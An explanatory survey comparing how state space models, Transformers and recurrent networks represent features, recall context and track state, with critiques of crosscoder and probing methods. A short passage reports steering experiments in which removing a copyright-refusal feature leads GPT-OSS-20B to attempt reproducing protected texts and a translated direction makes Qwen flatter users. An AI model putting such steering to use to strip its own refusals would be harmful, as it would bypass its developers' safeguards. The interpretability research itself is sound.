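In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) reported a much closer match than Wang and colleagues had. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each of 12,288 Mamba features, they found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They classified 99.98% of the Mamba features as aligned.

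The threshold for "aligned" was 0.35, which two equally frequent features reach if they share just over half their tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues chose it after seeing the scores, which ranged from 0.234 to 0.412. Even the best match was far from perfect, which is odd because Wang and colleagues found many nearly perfect matches between similar models.

Whether 0.35 is high depends on how often the features are active, which the paper doesn't report. If two unrelated features are each active on a share $p$ of tokens, their expected overlap is about $p/(2-p)$. That is 0.005 for features active on 1% of tokens, but 0.38 for features active on 55%. The researchers acknowledge that they need a baseline of random pairs. Without one, the 99.98% is not evidence that the architectures learn the same concepts.

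The paper also describes the three Mamba features that fell below the threshold. One responds to the "External links" heading of Wikipedia articles, another to the slashes in web addresses, and the last to an assortment of slashes, hyphens and capital letters. The researchers suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated formatting in one feature. But a smaller dictionary can also produce mixed features, as they point out, and Mamba's was less than half the size of Pythia's. Three features from one autoencoder are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

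### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by training one dictionary on both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the original version, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each input $x$, it reads the activations of models A and B and computes a single set of feature strengths $f_j(x)$. Each feature has a separate direction for each model:

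$$\hat{h}^A(x) = b^A + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B(x) = b^B + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^B.$$

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert\right).$$

The lengths of the directions show which model uses a feature. If $\lVert d_j^A \rVert / (\lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert)$ is about 0.5, both models use it equally. A value near 1 suggests that only A uses it, and a value near 0 suggests that only B does.

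### Shared features that look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model in two ways. Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1 and contributes a vector of length 1 to model A and one of length 0.15 to model B. For each model, the crosscoder minimises $(a - d)^2 + \lambda d$, where $a$ is the true length and $d$ is the learned one. The minimum is at $d = a - \lambda/2$, or at 0 if this is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the learned lengths are 0.8 and 0, so the feature appears to belong to A alone.

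The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses separate features for the two models to represent a concept they share. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $2\lambda$ when active with strength 1. Two exclusive features with one such direction each have the same total penalty, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature.

Both problems occurred in practice. In a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, 3,176 features seemed to exist only in the chat model. The researchers measured how much of the base model's activations each feature's direction could explain, and found that most of the features were not specific to the chat model.

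They recommend BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs instead of penalising length. Weak directions are then not pushed to zero, and a shared concept uses one of the limited places instead of two. Most of the features this version marked as exclusive passed the check, including features for questions about the model's own experiences, false statements by the user, and different reasons for refusing a request.

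Minder and colleagues tested whether these features matter for behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a reply, the half of the features that looked most exclusive closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, and the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the half that looked most exclusive did no better than the other half. Even the improved crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that is new in the chat model from an old one that has become active in different contexts.

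Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, suspected the opposite error, in which features exclusive to one model look shared. They trained two small language models from scratch, an ordinary one and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder marked many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share.

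A cosine near zero doesn't support this conclusion, because there is no reason to expect independently trained models to use the same direction for the same property. The crosscoder has separate directions for each model to allow for this. As a remedy, the researchers forced some features to have identical directions in both models, which makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned copy but not for two models trained independently. Their final count of 3,226 features found only in the ordinary model and 910 only in the other is therefore weak evidence about the architectures.

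### Differences between released models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used crosscoders to look for behavioural differences between released models from different developers. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All four models are Transformers, so "architecture" in the title refers to details such as width, depth and tokeniser. Where one tokeniser keeps "1989" whole and the other splits it into "198" and "9", they paired the activation at "1989" with the one at "9".

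A standard crosscoder has to reconstruct both models, which favours shared features. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average of 11% of their total length in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model and used them to reconstruct only that model. On artificial data with known differences, this method found more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false alarms. The number of exclusive features is fixed in advance, so it doesn't measure how different the models are.

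They searched the explanations of the reserved features for potentially concerning behaviour and tested candidates by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, or subtracting it:

| Model | Feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | More truthful answers on Tiananmen Square, which the model otherwise refuses to discuss |
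| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | No interpretable effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts to reproduce protected texts, mostly inaccurate |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Claims to be ChatGPT | Not described |

The DeepSeek model also had a feature for alignment with the Communist Party. The researchers expected the political features because of earlier work, but the copyright feature surprised them. Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method to find candidates, which other tests must then confirm.

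Steering shows that a feature affects the model it came from, but not that the other model lacks it. To test exclusivity, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer each direction. They then steered both models, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. All the features in the table received the highest exclusivity score. However, Armstrong and colleagues found with probes that a linear map can fail to transfer a property because it was fitted on unsuitable text, so the score is not conclusive.

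The researchers tested the shared features differently, by using them to translate a direction from Llama to Qwen. The direction, which they had found without the crosscoder, makes Llama flatter the user. Adding the translated direction to Qwen made it flatter the user in a very similar way.

The features found here also depend on the seed. In three runs with the same settings, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, while the American feature and the narrower ones, such as one on Taiwan's sovereignty, each appeared in two. If no exceptionalism feature appeared in Llama in a single run, that would therefore be weak evidence that Llama has none.

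### What a missing counterpart can prove

A feature may also lack a counterpart because the other dictionary divides the same property differently. Suppose one model has a feature for all country names, and the other has one for European countries and one for the rest, each covering half of the names. Neither has a correlation above about 0.71 with the general feature, although together they match it exactly. To check for this, researchers can train a linear probe, which can combine several features, to detect the property from the other model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information even though the dictionary has no single feature for it.

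If a feature recurs across seeds and neither a probe nor a linear map finds it in the other model, the two models probably represent the property differently. The other model may still have the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that Llama seems to have no direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's direction for alignment with the Communist Party, but they emphasise that Llama may still be aware of such alignment. Llama could represent the Party's positions nonlinearly, and could describe them if a user asked.

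## Recalling information from the context across architectures

Matching features shows which properties two models represent, but not how each model moves information from one token to another. Researchers can study this with tasks that require the model to retrieve something from earlier in its input. State space models often do worse than Transformers on these tasks, either because their state is too small or they haven't learned to use it.

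### Two ways to recall a pair

In associative recall, a model reads a list of keys, each followed by its value, then sees one of the keys again and must output its value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the correct output is 3.

A model can use induction to recall that 3 followed C earlier in the context, as induction heads do in a Transformer. An earlier layer stores at 3 the information that C came before it, and a later layer finds this information when C appears again as the query. In direct retrieval, a single layer brings 3 to the query's position, without an earlier layer having stored the link at 3.

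To tell the two apart, Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models from scratch on about 100,000 lists of 32 pairs, with a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. They then used interchange interventions, in which they replaced the relevant key in the list with another token to hide the answer, then restored the original activation at one position between the two layers. If restoring it at "3" brings the answer back, the first layer had moved the key there, as induction requires. If restoring it at the final C brings the answer back, the first layer had already retrieved the answer.

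The table shows the probability of the correct answer for models with 256 dimensions. Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention that takes less compute. DeltaNet, Hyena and H3 are other alternatives to ordinary attention.

| Architecture | Intact list | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
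| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
| H3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The Transformer and Based use induction, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena use direct retrieval. H3 didn't learn the task, so we can't infer a mechanism from its row. Based and Mamba both do well, but restoring the key helps in completely different places in the two models.

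Each row describes the best of several runs with different learning rates, so the table doesn't show how much the mechanism varies between seeds. The mechanism can vary within an architecture. In a Mamba model with 32 dimensions, for example, restoring the activation at the key itself worked best, which means the second layer did the retrieval.

### What Mamba's short convolution does

In direct retrieval, a single layer retrieves the information, but the term does not specify how. Each Mamba layer applies a short convolution, here over four tokens, before updating its state. Arora and colleagues restored the key at the output of this convolution instead of between the layers. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution had moved the key's information to the next key.

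In the example, the link between C and 3 therefore forms at F, where the convolution's window covers both halves of the pair ("2 C 3 F"). The state stores the pair, and the same layer retrieves the 3 when C appears again. This matches the one-token delay that Wang and colleagues found in a Mamba model trained on ordinary text.

Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs a kind of induction, since it links first and fetches afterwards. Unlike a Transformer, Mamba can do both steps within one layer. Their one-layer results fit this explanation, as Mamba reached 96% accuracy while the Transformer failed. With two layers, Mamba reached 91%.

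Mamba also failed without the convolution or with a convolution window of one token. A window of two tokens was enough for it to learn the task. But a short convolution doesn't guarantee success, because Hyena has one and still failed.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, report a conflicting result. They used a version of the task with several queries per list, and their one-layer Mamba reached 99% accuracy with the convolution and 98% without it. The extra queries give the model more to learn from in each list, and Okpekpe and Orvieto also searched learning rates more finely. Either difference could explain the conflict. Their ablation measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show where a Mamba without the convolution links the key to the value.

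The two studies' results do agree for Transformers. Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer Transformer scored 2%, and adding a convolution raised this to 99%. A short convolution can evidently do the linking that otherwise requires a Transformer's first layer.

### Pairs that are not side by side

A fixed window works in associative recall because every value directly follows its key, but in ordinary language the distance between them varies. After "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", a model should predict "John", and it should do the same if the text begins "John decided to have chicken".

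Arora and colleagues therefore designed a task called Associative Treecall. A random grammar generates strings with a tree structure, in which one symbol of each phrase is the parent of the others. The model must name the parent of a given symbol. The number of symbols between a symbol and its parent varies, so the model can't find the parent by always looking the same distance away.

Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on this task, and most architectures used the same mechanism as before. But Mamba no longer needed its convolution. At 256 dimensions, the version without it gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, slightly more than Based (92.2%). In that version, restoring the key now worked mainly at the value, so it had learned induction over two layers, as a Transformer does. The mechanism therefore depends on the task and the other available components as well as the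 architecture.

Neither mechanism was clearly better at generalising. When the researchers kept a fifth of the possible question–answer pairs out of training, all the architectures did much worse on those pairs. The Transformer's accuracy, for example, fell from 95.6% on familiar pairs to 68.1% on new ones.

### How much a fixed-size state can copy

A fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information, however well the model links its pairs. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Repeat After Me* for the task of repeating a random string.

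Suppose the state has 8 bits, so it can take $2^8 = 256$ different values. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on the state, so it can produce at most 256 different outputs. A four-letter alphabet has $4^5 = 1{,}024$ strings of length five. The model can therefore copy at most a quarter of them correctly, whatever its weights.

For a state of $b$ bits and strings of $L$ letters from an alphabet of $D$,

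$$\text{share copied correctly} \;\le\; \frac{2^b}{D^L} = 2^{\,b - L\log_2 D}.$$

Each bit missing from a model's state halves the share of strings it can reproduce, so the state must grow in proportion to the length of the string. This limit applies to every model with a fixed-size state, including LSTMs. Adding weights doesn't help unless the state grows too.

A Transformer avoids this limit because it keeps activations for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the last $n$ letters and copies the letter that followed. It fails only if the string contains the same $n$ letters twice. For a random string of $L$ letters from an alphabet of $D$, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2/D^n$, which is less than 1% when $D = 26$, $L = 300$ and $n = 5$.

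Trained Transformers seem to do something similar. When the researchers planted repeated sequences in the strings, accuracy dropped only when the repeats were longer than four letters, as one would expect if the model matches about five letters at a time.

### Failures well below the limit

A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has 32,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so this state could hold roughly 2,000 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues found that models failed long before reaching that limit.

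Mamba and an LSTM were trained on strings of up to 50 letters until both copied them perfectly. Their accuracy fell to zero when the strings were slightly longer. Fifty random letters take only 235 bits to store, so a lack of memory can't explain the drop. The models had learned to copy only strings of the lengths they were trained on.

Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that training is the main difference between the architectures. In over 3,000 runs, Transformers learned recall and copying at a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba succeeded only in a narrow window and scored near zero outside it. A coarse search can miss this window and make the architecture look incapable. Shape mattered too, as their results for copying show:

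| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Each Mamba layer has its own state, whose size is proportional to the model's width. The 24-layer model therefore had more total state than the wide one but copied far worse, so total state size doesn't explain this result either.

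Poor optimisation may also have affected the recall results of Arora and colleagues. DeltaNet's probability of answering correctly fell from 85% at 64 dimensions to 56% at 128, though a wider model should be able to store more. But Okpekpe and Orvieto are wrong if they mean that Transformers have no advantage in what they can express, because no learning rate removes the counting limit, which takes effect once the text is long enough.

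### Gather and aggregate heads in pretrained models

These small models each learned one task. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for the mechanism in three pretrained language models: Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer; Falcon-Mamba-7B; and Llamba-8B, a state space model trained to imitate Llama. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which the model answers with a letter from A to D. The model must identify the correct answer and find its letter.

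In all three models, a few heads find the right answer option in two steps. (In a state space model, a head is a part of the layer with its own share of the state.) A gather head collects information about each option into the vector at the option's last token. Then, at the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer compares these summaries and retrieves the right one.

In Llama, the researchers removed every layer after the 18th and, in the last two remaining layers, all heads except one gather head and one aggregate head. The model still scored 66% on MMLU. Without either of the two heads, its score fell to about 25%, the level of guessing, while its score on knowledge tests stayed at 39%.

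The full Llama model depends less on these two heads. On a recall task with 20 pairs, it scored 85.6%, compared with 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. Other heads must therefore perform some of the same functions.

The state space models recall information from the context less precisely. Their aggregate heads also pick up tokens next to the summaries, and the models need more of these heads. After pruning, Llama kept 98% of its full score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%.

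To test whether this explains the gap in accuracy, Bick and colleagues used a version of Llamba in which each layer had learned separately to imitate a layer of Llama. This version scored close to Llama on knowledge (64% against 69%) but far below it on MMLU (33% against 67%). They then replaced one layer at a time with the original from Llama. Most replacements made little difference to the MMLU score or lowered it, but replacing the layer that contains the main aggregate heads raised it to 50%. Replacing only two heads in that layer had the same effect.

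This is good evidence that a few heads cause much of the gap on MMLU. It is weaker evidence that the two architectures develop the same mechanism independently, because Llamba learned from Llama and has its gather and aggregate heads in the same layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is the only independent example.

Bick and colleagues see a conflict between their results and the finding that small state space models retrieve directly, and attribute it to the use of shallow models and artificial tasks. But inside Mamba's layers, the small models also link first and fetch afterwards, which resolves much of the conflict. The short convolution covers only four tokens, too few for a whole answer option, so a pretrained model needs something broader to collect it. The tree task shows that Mamba can learn to do this over two layers.

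### When the question comes first

If capacity were the main problem, asking the question before the text should help, because the model could then ignore everything irrelevant. Jelassi and colleagues tested this with small models that had to find a short sequence in a string and output what followed it. Mamba and the LSTM generalised perfectly to strings longer than those in training when the sequence came before the string, but failed on them when it came after.

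Pretrained Mamba models don't benefit as much from knowing in advance what to look up. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, a name followed by a phone book that contained it. Because the name came first, the models had to remember only one ten-digit number, about 33 bits, but their accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books.

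The explanation lies in how Mamba decides what to store. In simplified form, its state update is

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t,$$

where $A$ is negative and the gate $\Delta_t$ depends on the current token's vector $x_t$. A large gate writes the token strongly and erases much of the old state. A small gate does the reverse. If $A = -1$, a gate of 0.01 keeps 99% of the state at each token, but less than 1% of it survives 500 such tokens. The gates must therefore be large at the right phone number and very small elsewhere.

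Yarden and colleagues copied the gates at the ten digits of the right number from a run with the word "target" into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level it had with the word, and the reverse swap removed the benefit. Multiplying these gates by a constant could make accuracy almost perfect. So the state had enough room and the rest of the model could use what it stored, but the gates were too small when the model read those digits.

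The cause seems to be timing. With the word "target", a linear probe could identify a token as part of the right entry from its vector after one or two layers. Without the word, this took nearly ten layers, and the gates reflected it only several layers later. But swapping the gates helped most in the early and middle layers, some of which had to select what to store before their gates reflected which entry mattered.

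Jelassi and colleagues' small models learned to select what they needed, so the architecture doesn't rule out such selection. Training on ordinary text may reward a model too little for carrying a question that far. Yarden and colleagues also consider a possible design flaw: each gate receives only the current token's vector, and the model needs many layers to get the question into that vector.

### What this means for hybrid models

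Hybrid models combine state space layers with some attention layers, and the attention layers do most of the retrieval. In Zamba2-7B, Bick and colleagues disabled aggregation in nine attention heads and left the state space layers intact. The model's MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its score on knowledge tasks stayed at about 70%.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention from two RecurrentGemma models and from Jamba, then asked them to find a fact hidden in a long text. All three scored 0%, even when the prompt repeated the text. With only about 15% of its attention heads, Jamba still retrieved the fact almost perfectly and scored six points lower on MMLU, compared with about 42 points lower with none.

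Michalak and Abreu found that the state space layers in the models they tested contribute nothing to retrieval. Such layers can retrieve, though, since Mamba does so without any attention. The attention layers probably learn retrieval first during training because it is easier for them, which leaves little training signal for the state space layers to learn it.

A hybrid may therefore need very few attention heads. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) kept the 20 heads of Llama-3.2-1B that mattered most for retrieval and converted the other 492 into state space heads. Only 5 of the converted heads had a comparable effect on retrieval. Bick and colleagues suggest placing attention near the middle of the network, where they found the gather-and-aggregate heads in all three of their models.

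Perplexity is a poor guide to how much attention a hybrid model needs. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) found that removing the linear-attention or state space parts of Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 raised perplexity more than removing attention did. Choosing which parts to keep by perplexity alone could therefore remove the attention heads that retrieval depends on.

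The kind of attention also matters. Jamba's attention covers the whole input, so its memory grows with input length. RecurrentGemma's covers only the last 2,048 tokens, so its total memory is fixed and the counting limit still applies.

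## Nested structure and changing state across architectures

A recall task only requires the model to find an answer that appears in the context. Other tasks require it to work out something that no single word states, such as which words of a sentence belong together or where an object is after a series of moves. In early comparisons, recurrent networks did better than Transformers at both sentence structure and tracking changing state. The difference on sentence structure depends heavily on how researchers train the models, while the difference on changing state comes partly from a limit of the architecture.

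### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn "The child is tired" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A learner could infer a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules also give the correct question for "The child is watching a dog that can swim". They differ on "The child who can swim is tired", where the hierarchical rule gives "Is the child who can swim tired?" and the linear rule gives "Can the child who swim is tired?". If the training data contain no questions like this, both rules fit the data, so the rule a network follows on such questions reflects its own bias.

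Early results suggested that a model's architecture affects how well it learns nested structure. *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure* (Tran, Bisazza and Monz, 2018) found that LSTMs did better than Transformers on subject–verb agreement. *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) found that, among recurrent networks trained on ambiguous data like the questions above, only those with the sentence's tree built into their design consistently preferred the hierarchical rule across tasks.

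Later experiments kept the Transformer and changed its training. Murty and colleagues (2023) continued training long after accuracy on familiar sentences had stopped improving, and the models then began to generalise hierarchically. Ahuja and colleagues (2024) found that training models to predict every word of the text led to the hierarchical rule, while objectives that score only the resulting question often did not. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) changed the data and found that sentences with a clause nested in the middle encouraged the hierarchical rule. With intermediate mixtures of sentences, runs that differed only in their seed could settle on different rules. A Transformer that follows the linear rule may therefore have been trained too briefly or on too few nested clauses.

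### Which part of recurrence helps with agreement

Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, tried to find out why LSTMs are better at agreement. They named three properties of recurrent networks: reading words in order, compressing the past into a limited memory, and applying the same function at every step. They trained an LSTM and three Transformers, two of which had some of these properties, on about 121,000 of the Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues. The models predicted directly whether the verb would be singular or plural.

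The last column of the table shows the average accuracy across groups of test sentences, with one group for each number of misleading nouns, so the rare hard sentences count as much as the common easy ones.

| Model | All sentences | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 95.4% | 71.7% |
| Transformer that can't look ahead | 96.4% | 74.2% |
| The same, with one set of weights for all layers | 96.9% | 80.6% |
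| LSTM | 97.7% | 92.8% |

The Transformers fitted the training data slightly better than the LSTM (at least 99.6%, against 98.6%), so they had enough capacity. Scores also varied less between runs as the models became more recurrent. Across four runs, the standard deviation of the score in the last column was 2.4 percentage points for the ordinary Transformer and 0.07 for the LSTM.

The table doesn't cleanly separate the three properties. The Transformer with shared weights was twice as wide as the others, to make up for its fewer weights, and the LSTM differs from it in much more than its memory. The objective also matters a lot. When the models learned to predict the next word instead, the LSTM averaged 94.0% over the groups and a Transformer of similar size averaged 91.9%, a gap of 2 points instead of 21. A smaller Transformer had better perplexity than the LSTM (55.3 against 56.7) but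 scored lower on agreement, at 92.6%.

### A recurrent teacher for a Transformer

Abnar and colleagues then tested whether a Transformer can acquire the LSTM's way of generalising through distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher. The student minimises

$$-\sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x).$$

If the LSTM teacher gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 after "the keys to the cabinet", the student's target for "plural" is also 0.8, whether or not "plural" is correct. The student's training uses neither the correct labels nor the teacher's activations.

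For models that predict the next word, the average accuracy over the groups was:

| Student | No teacher | Teacher of the same design | LSTM teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 91.9% | 89.6% | 93.0% |
| Small Transformer | 92.6% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

Both students learned more from the LSTM than from a teacher with their own architecture, so the benefit doesn't come from distillation itself. Distillation also hurt performance, and the small Transformer did slightly worse with the LSTM teacher than with none. The gains were more consistent when the models predicted the verb's number directly. The Transformer that can't look ahead rose from 96.4% to 97.2% on all sentences, and the one with shared weights rose from 96.9% to 97.5%, close to the LSTM's 97.7%. So these Transformers can represent a better solution than the one they find without a teacher.

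The students' representations changed too. The researchers compared the models' activations in the layer before the output on 1,000 sentences, using a measure much like CKA. They drew a two-dimensional map that placed similar models close together. Among the models that predict the next word, the students of LSTMs lay closer to the LSTMs than ordinary Transformers did. Among those that predict the verb's number, the students had moved away from ordinary Transformers. The map distorts some distances, so it is better evidence that the representations shifted than of how far they shifted.

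Abnar (2023) also compares individual errors in the Amsterdam thesis *Inductive Biases for Learning Natural Language*. The student's errors were more like those of its LSTM teacher, and of a second LSTM not used in its training, than those of an ordinary Transformer. The student had therefore learned something LSTMs have in common, not just behavior specific to its teacher.

The thesis also removes the teacher partway through and continues training on ordinary text. The student's perplexity improved slightly. The results for agreement are inconsistent, since the main text reports no change and a figure caption reports a drop. In both accounts, the student kept an advantage over a Transformer that never had a teacher.

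An LSTM and a Transformer have different sets of weights, so no straight line connects a student to its teacher in the loss landscape. Abnar instead tested whether two students end up in the same basin, using only image networks that recognise handwritten digits. Two plain networks with the same initial weights but different training seeds had a large loss barrier between them, while two convolutional networks had none. When two plain networks learned from the same teacher, the barrier was small, whether the teacher was plain or convolutional. Sharing a teacher therefore seems to be enough to lower the barrier between students, even if the teacher has no better inductive bias to pass on. Abnar did not test whether Transformers taught by an LSTM share a basin.

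The digit experiments also show that the transfer can be incomplete. On digits shifted from their usual position, a convolutional network scored 98%, a plain network 37%, and a plain network with a convolutional teacher 51%. When the student learned from shifted digits labelled by the teacher, it reached 98%. The student mostly copied the teacher's behaviour on the kind of input it saw in training, and learned only part of the teacher's ability to generalise.

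### Tracking three objects through a series of swaps

Abnar distinguishes biases that make a solution harder to learn from those that exclude it. The agreement gap comes from the first kind, since a teacher can reduce it. Researchers have proved that the second kind excludes some solutions for tracking a changing state.

Take three objects in a row, A, B and C. Swap the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again:

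$$ABC \to BAC \to BCA \to CBA.$$

The order of the swaps matters, because doing the second swap before the first gives CAB instead of BCA. A recurrent network can keep the current arrangement in its hidden state and update it after each swap. A Transformer that used one layer per swap would run out of layers on a long sequence.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) examines how Transformers can avoid this. It studies finite automata, systems with a limited number of states in which the current state and the input determine the next state. A shortcut is a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence.

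One shortcut combines the moves with each other instead of applying them one at a time. A fourth swap in the example, of the second and third objects, would turn CBA into CAB. The first two swaps together move the front object to the back, and so do the last two. Doing this twice takes ABC to BCA and then to CAB, the same result. The first layer combines neighbouring moves into pairs, the next combines those pairs, and so on. Seven layers can combine up to $2^7 = 128$ moves, which is enough for 100. Liu and colleagues prove that a shortcut of this kind exists for every finite automaton.

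A Transformer can simulate some automata with a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. For example, to find out whether a light is on after many flips of a switch, it can use attention to count the flips in one step and then check whether the count is odd.

The three objects also have such a solution. Every move is a rotation, possibly followed by a swap of the first two objects. For example, swapping the second and third is the same as rotating one place to the right and then swapping the first two. A swap reverses the direction of every rotation after it, so a network can count the swaps before each rotation, flip the rotation's sign if the count is odd, and add the rotations modulo 3. In the three-swap example, the only rotation is to the right and comes after one swap, so it counts as one to the left. The three swaps reduce to one, so the total is one rotation to the left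 followed by a swap, which takes ABC to BCA and then to CBA.

With five objects, no fixed number of layers is enough, assuming the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, and NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the length. Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

In experiments, Transformers with ordinary training learned shortcuts for many automata. According to Liu and colleagues, these shortcuts were brittle, failing on sequence lengths the models had not seen. With limited supervision, the Transformers also did worse than recurrent networks. When trained to write out the intermediate states, they learned a step-by-step solution instead.

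### Why Mamba's state doesn't solve the problem

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove that common state space models can't track swaps as easily as a recurrent network can, even though they also pass a state from token to token. Their argument concerns the matrix $A_t$ in the update $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$.

Suppose the state records the position of object A, starting with $(1,0,0)$. To swap the first two positions, $A_t$ has to be

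$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns the state into $(0,1,0)$. In Mamba, $A_t$ depends on the token but is diagonal, so it can only rescale each number in the state and never move one to another place. In S4, an earlier state space model, $A_t$ is the same for every token, so it can't represent different swaps.

The proof also covers models with several layers and less obvious encodings. Unrolling the update over many tokens gives a long product of the matrices $A_t$. If the matrices are diagonal, computing the product only requires multiplying corresponding entries, and if they are all equal, the product is a power of one matrix. Circuits of fixed depth can compute both, so S4 and Mamba stay within TC⁰ for any fixed number of layers, as Transformers do. Assuming again that the two classes differ, none of these models can track five objects through arbitrarily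 many swaps, although a recurrent network with one layer can.

To test this, Merrill and colleagues trained models on three problems with 60 possible states each, and recorded how many layers a model needed to get over 90% of the sequences entirely right. The first problem was a version of the five-object task. The second also depends on the order of the moves, but circuits of fixed depth can solve it. The third was addition modulo 60. The recurrent network needed only one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences grew longer on both order-sensitive problems, although the theory doesn't require this for the second. Either these architectures can't express the solution to that problem or training doesn't find it. The Transformer needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more, so the three architectures perform differently in practice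 despite their shared limit.

### Designs that lift the limit

Merrill and colleagues suggest two changes. The first adds a nonlinearity to each state update, which turns the model into an ordinary recurrent network that is hard to train in parallel. The second uses a full matrix $A_t$ that depends on the current token. This kind of model can still be trained in parallel, and theirs learned the five-object task with one layer.

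A full matrix for every token is expensive, so practical designs use matrices with a simple structure. DeltaNet uses

$$A_t = I - \beta_t\, k_t k_t^\top,$$

where $k_t$ is a vector of length 1. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives the eigenvalues of this matrix, which are 1 in every direction except $k_t$ and $1-\beta_t$ along $k_t$. With $k_t = (1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta_t = 2$, the result is exactly the swap matrix above. With $\beta_t = 1$, the matrix replaces the first two entries by their average, so the model can no longer tell which position held the object. Early versions kept $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, which rules out swaps. Allowing values up to 2 adds negative eigenvalues and makes swaps possible.

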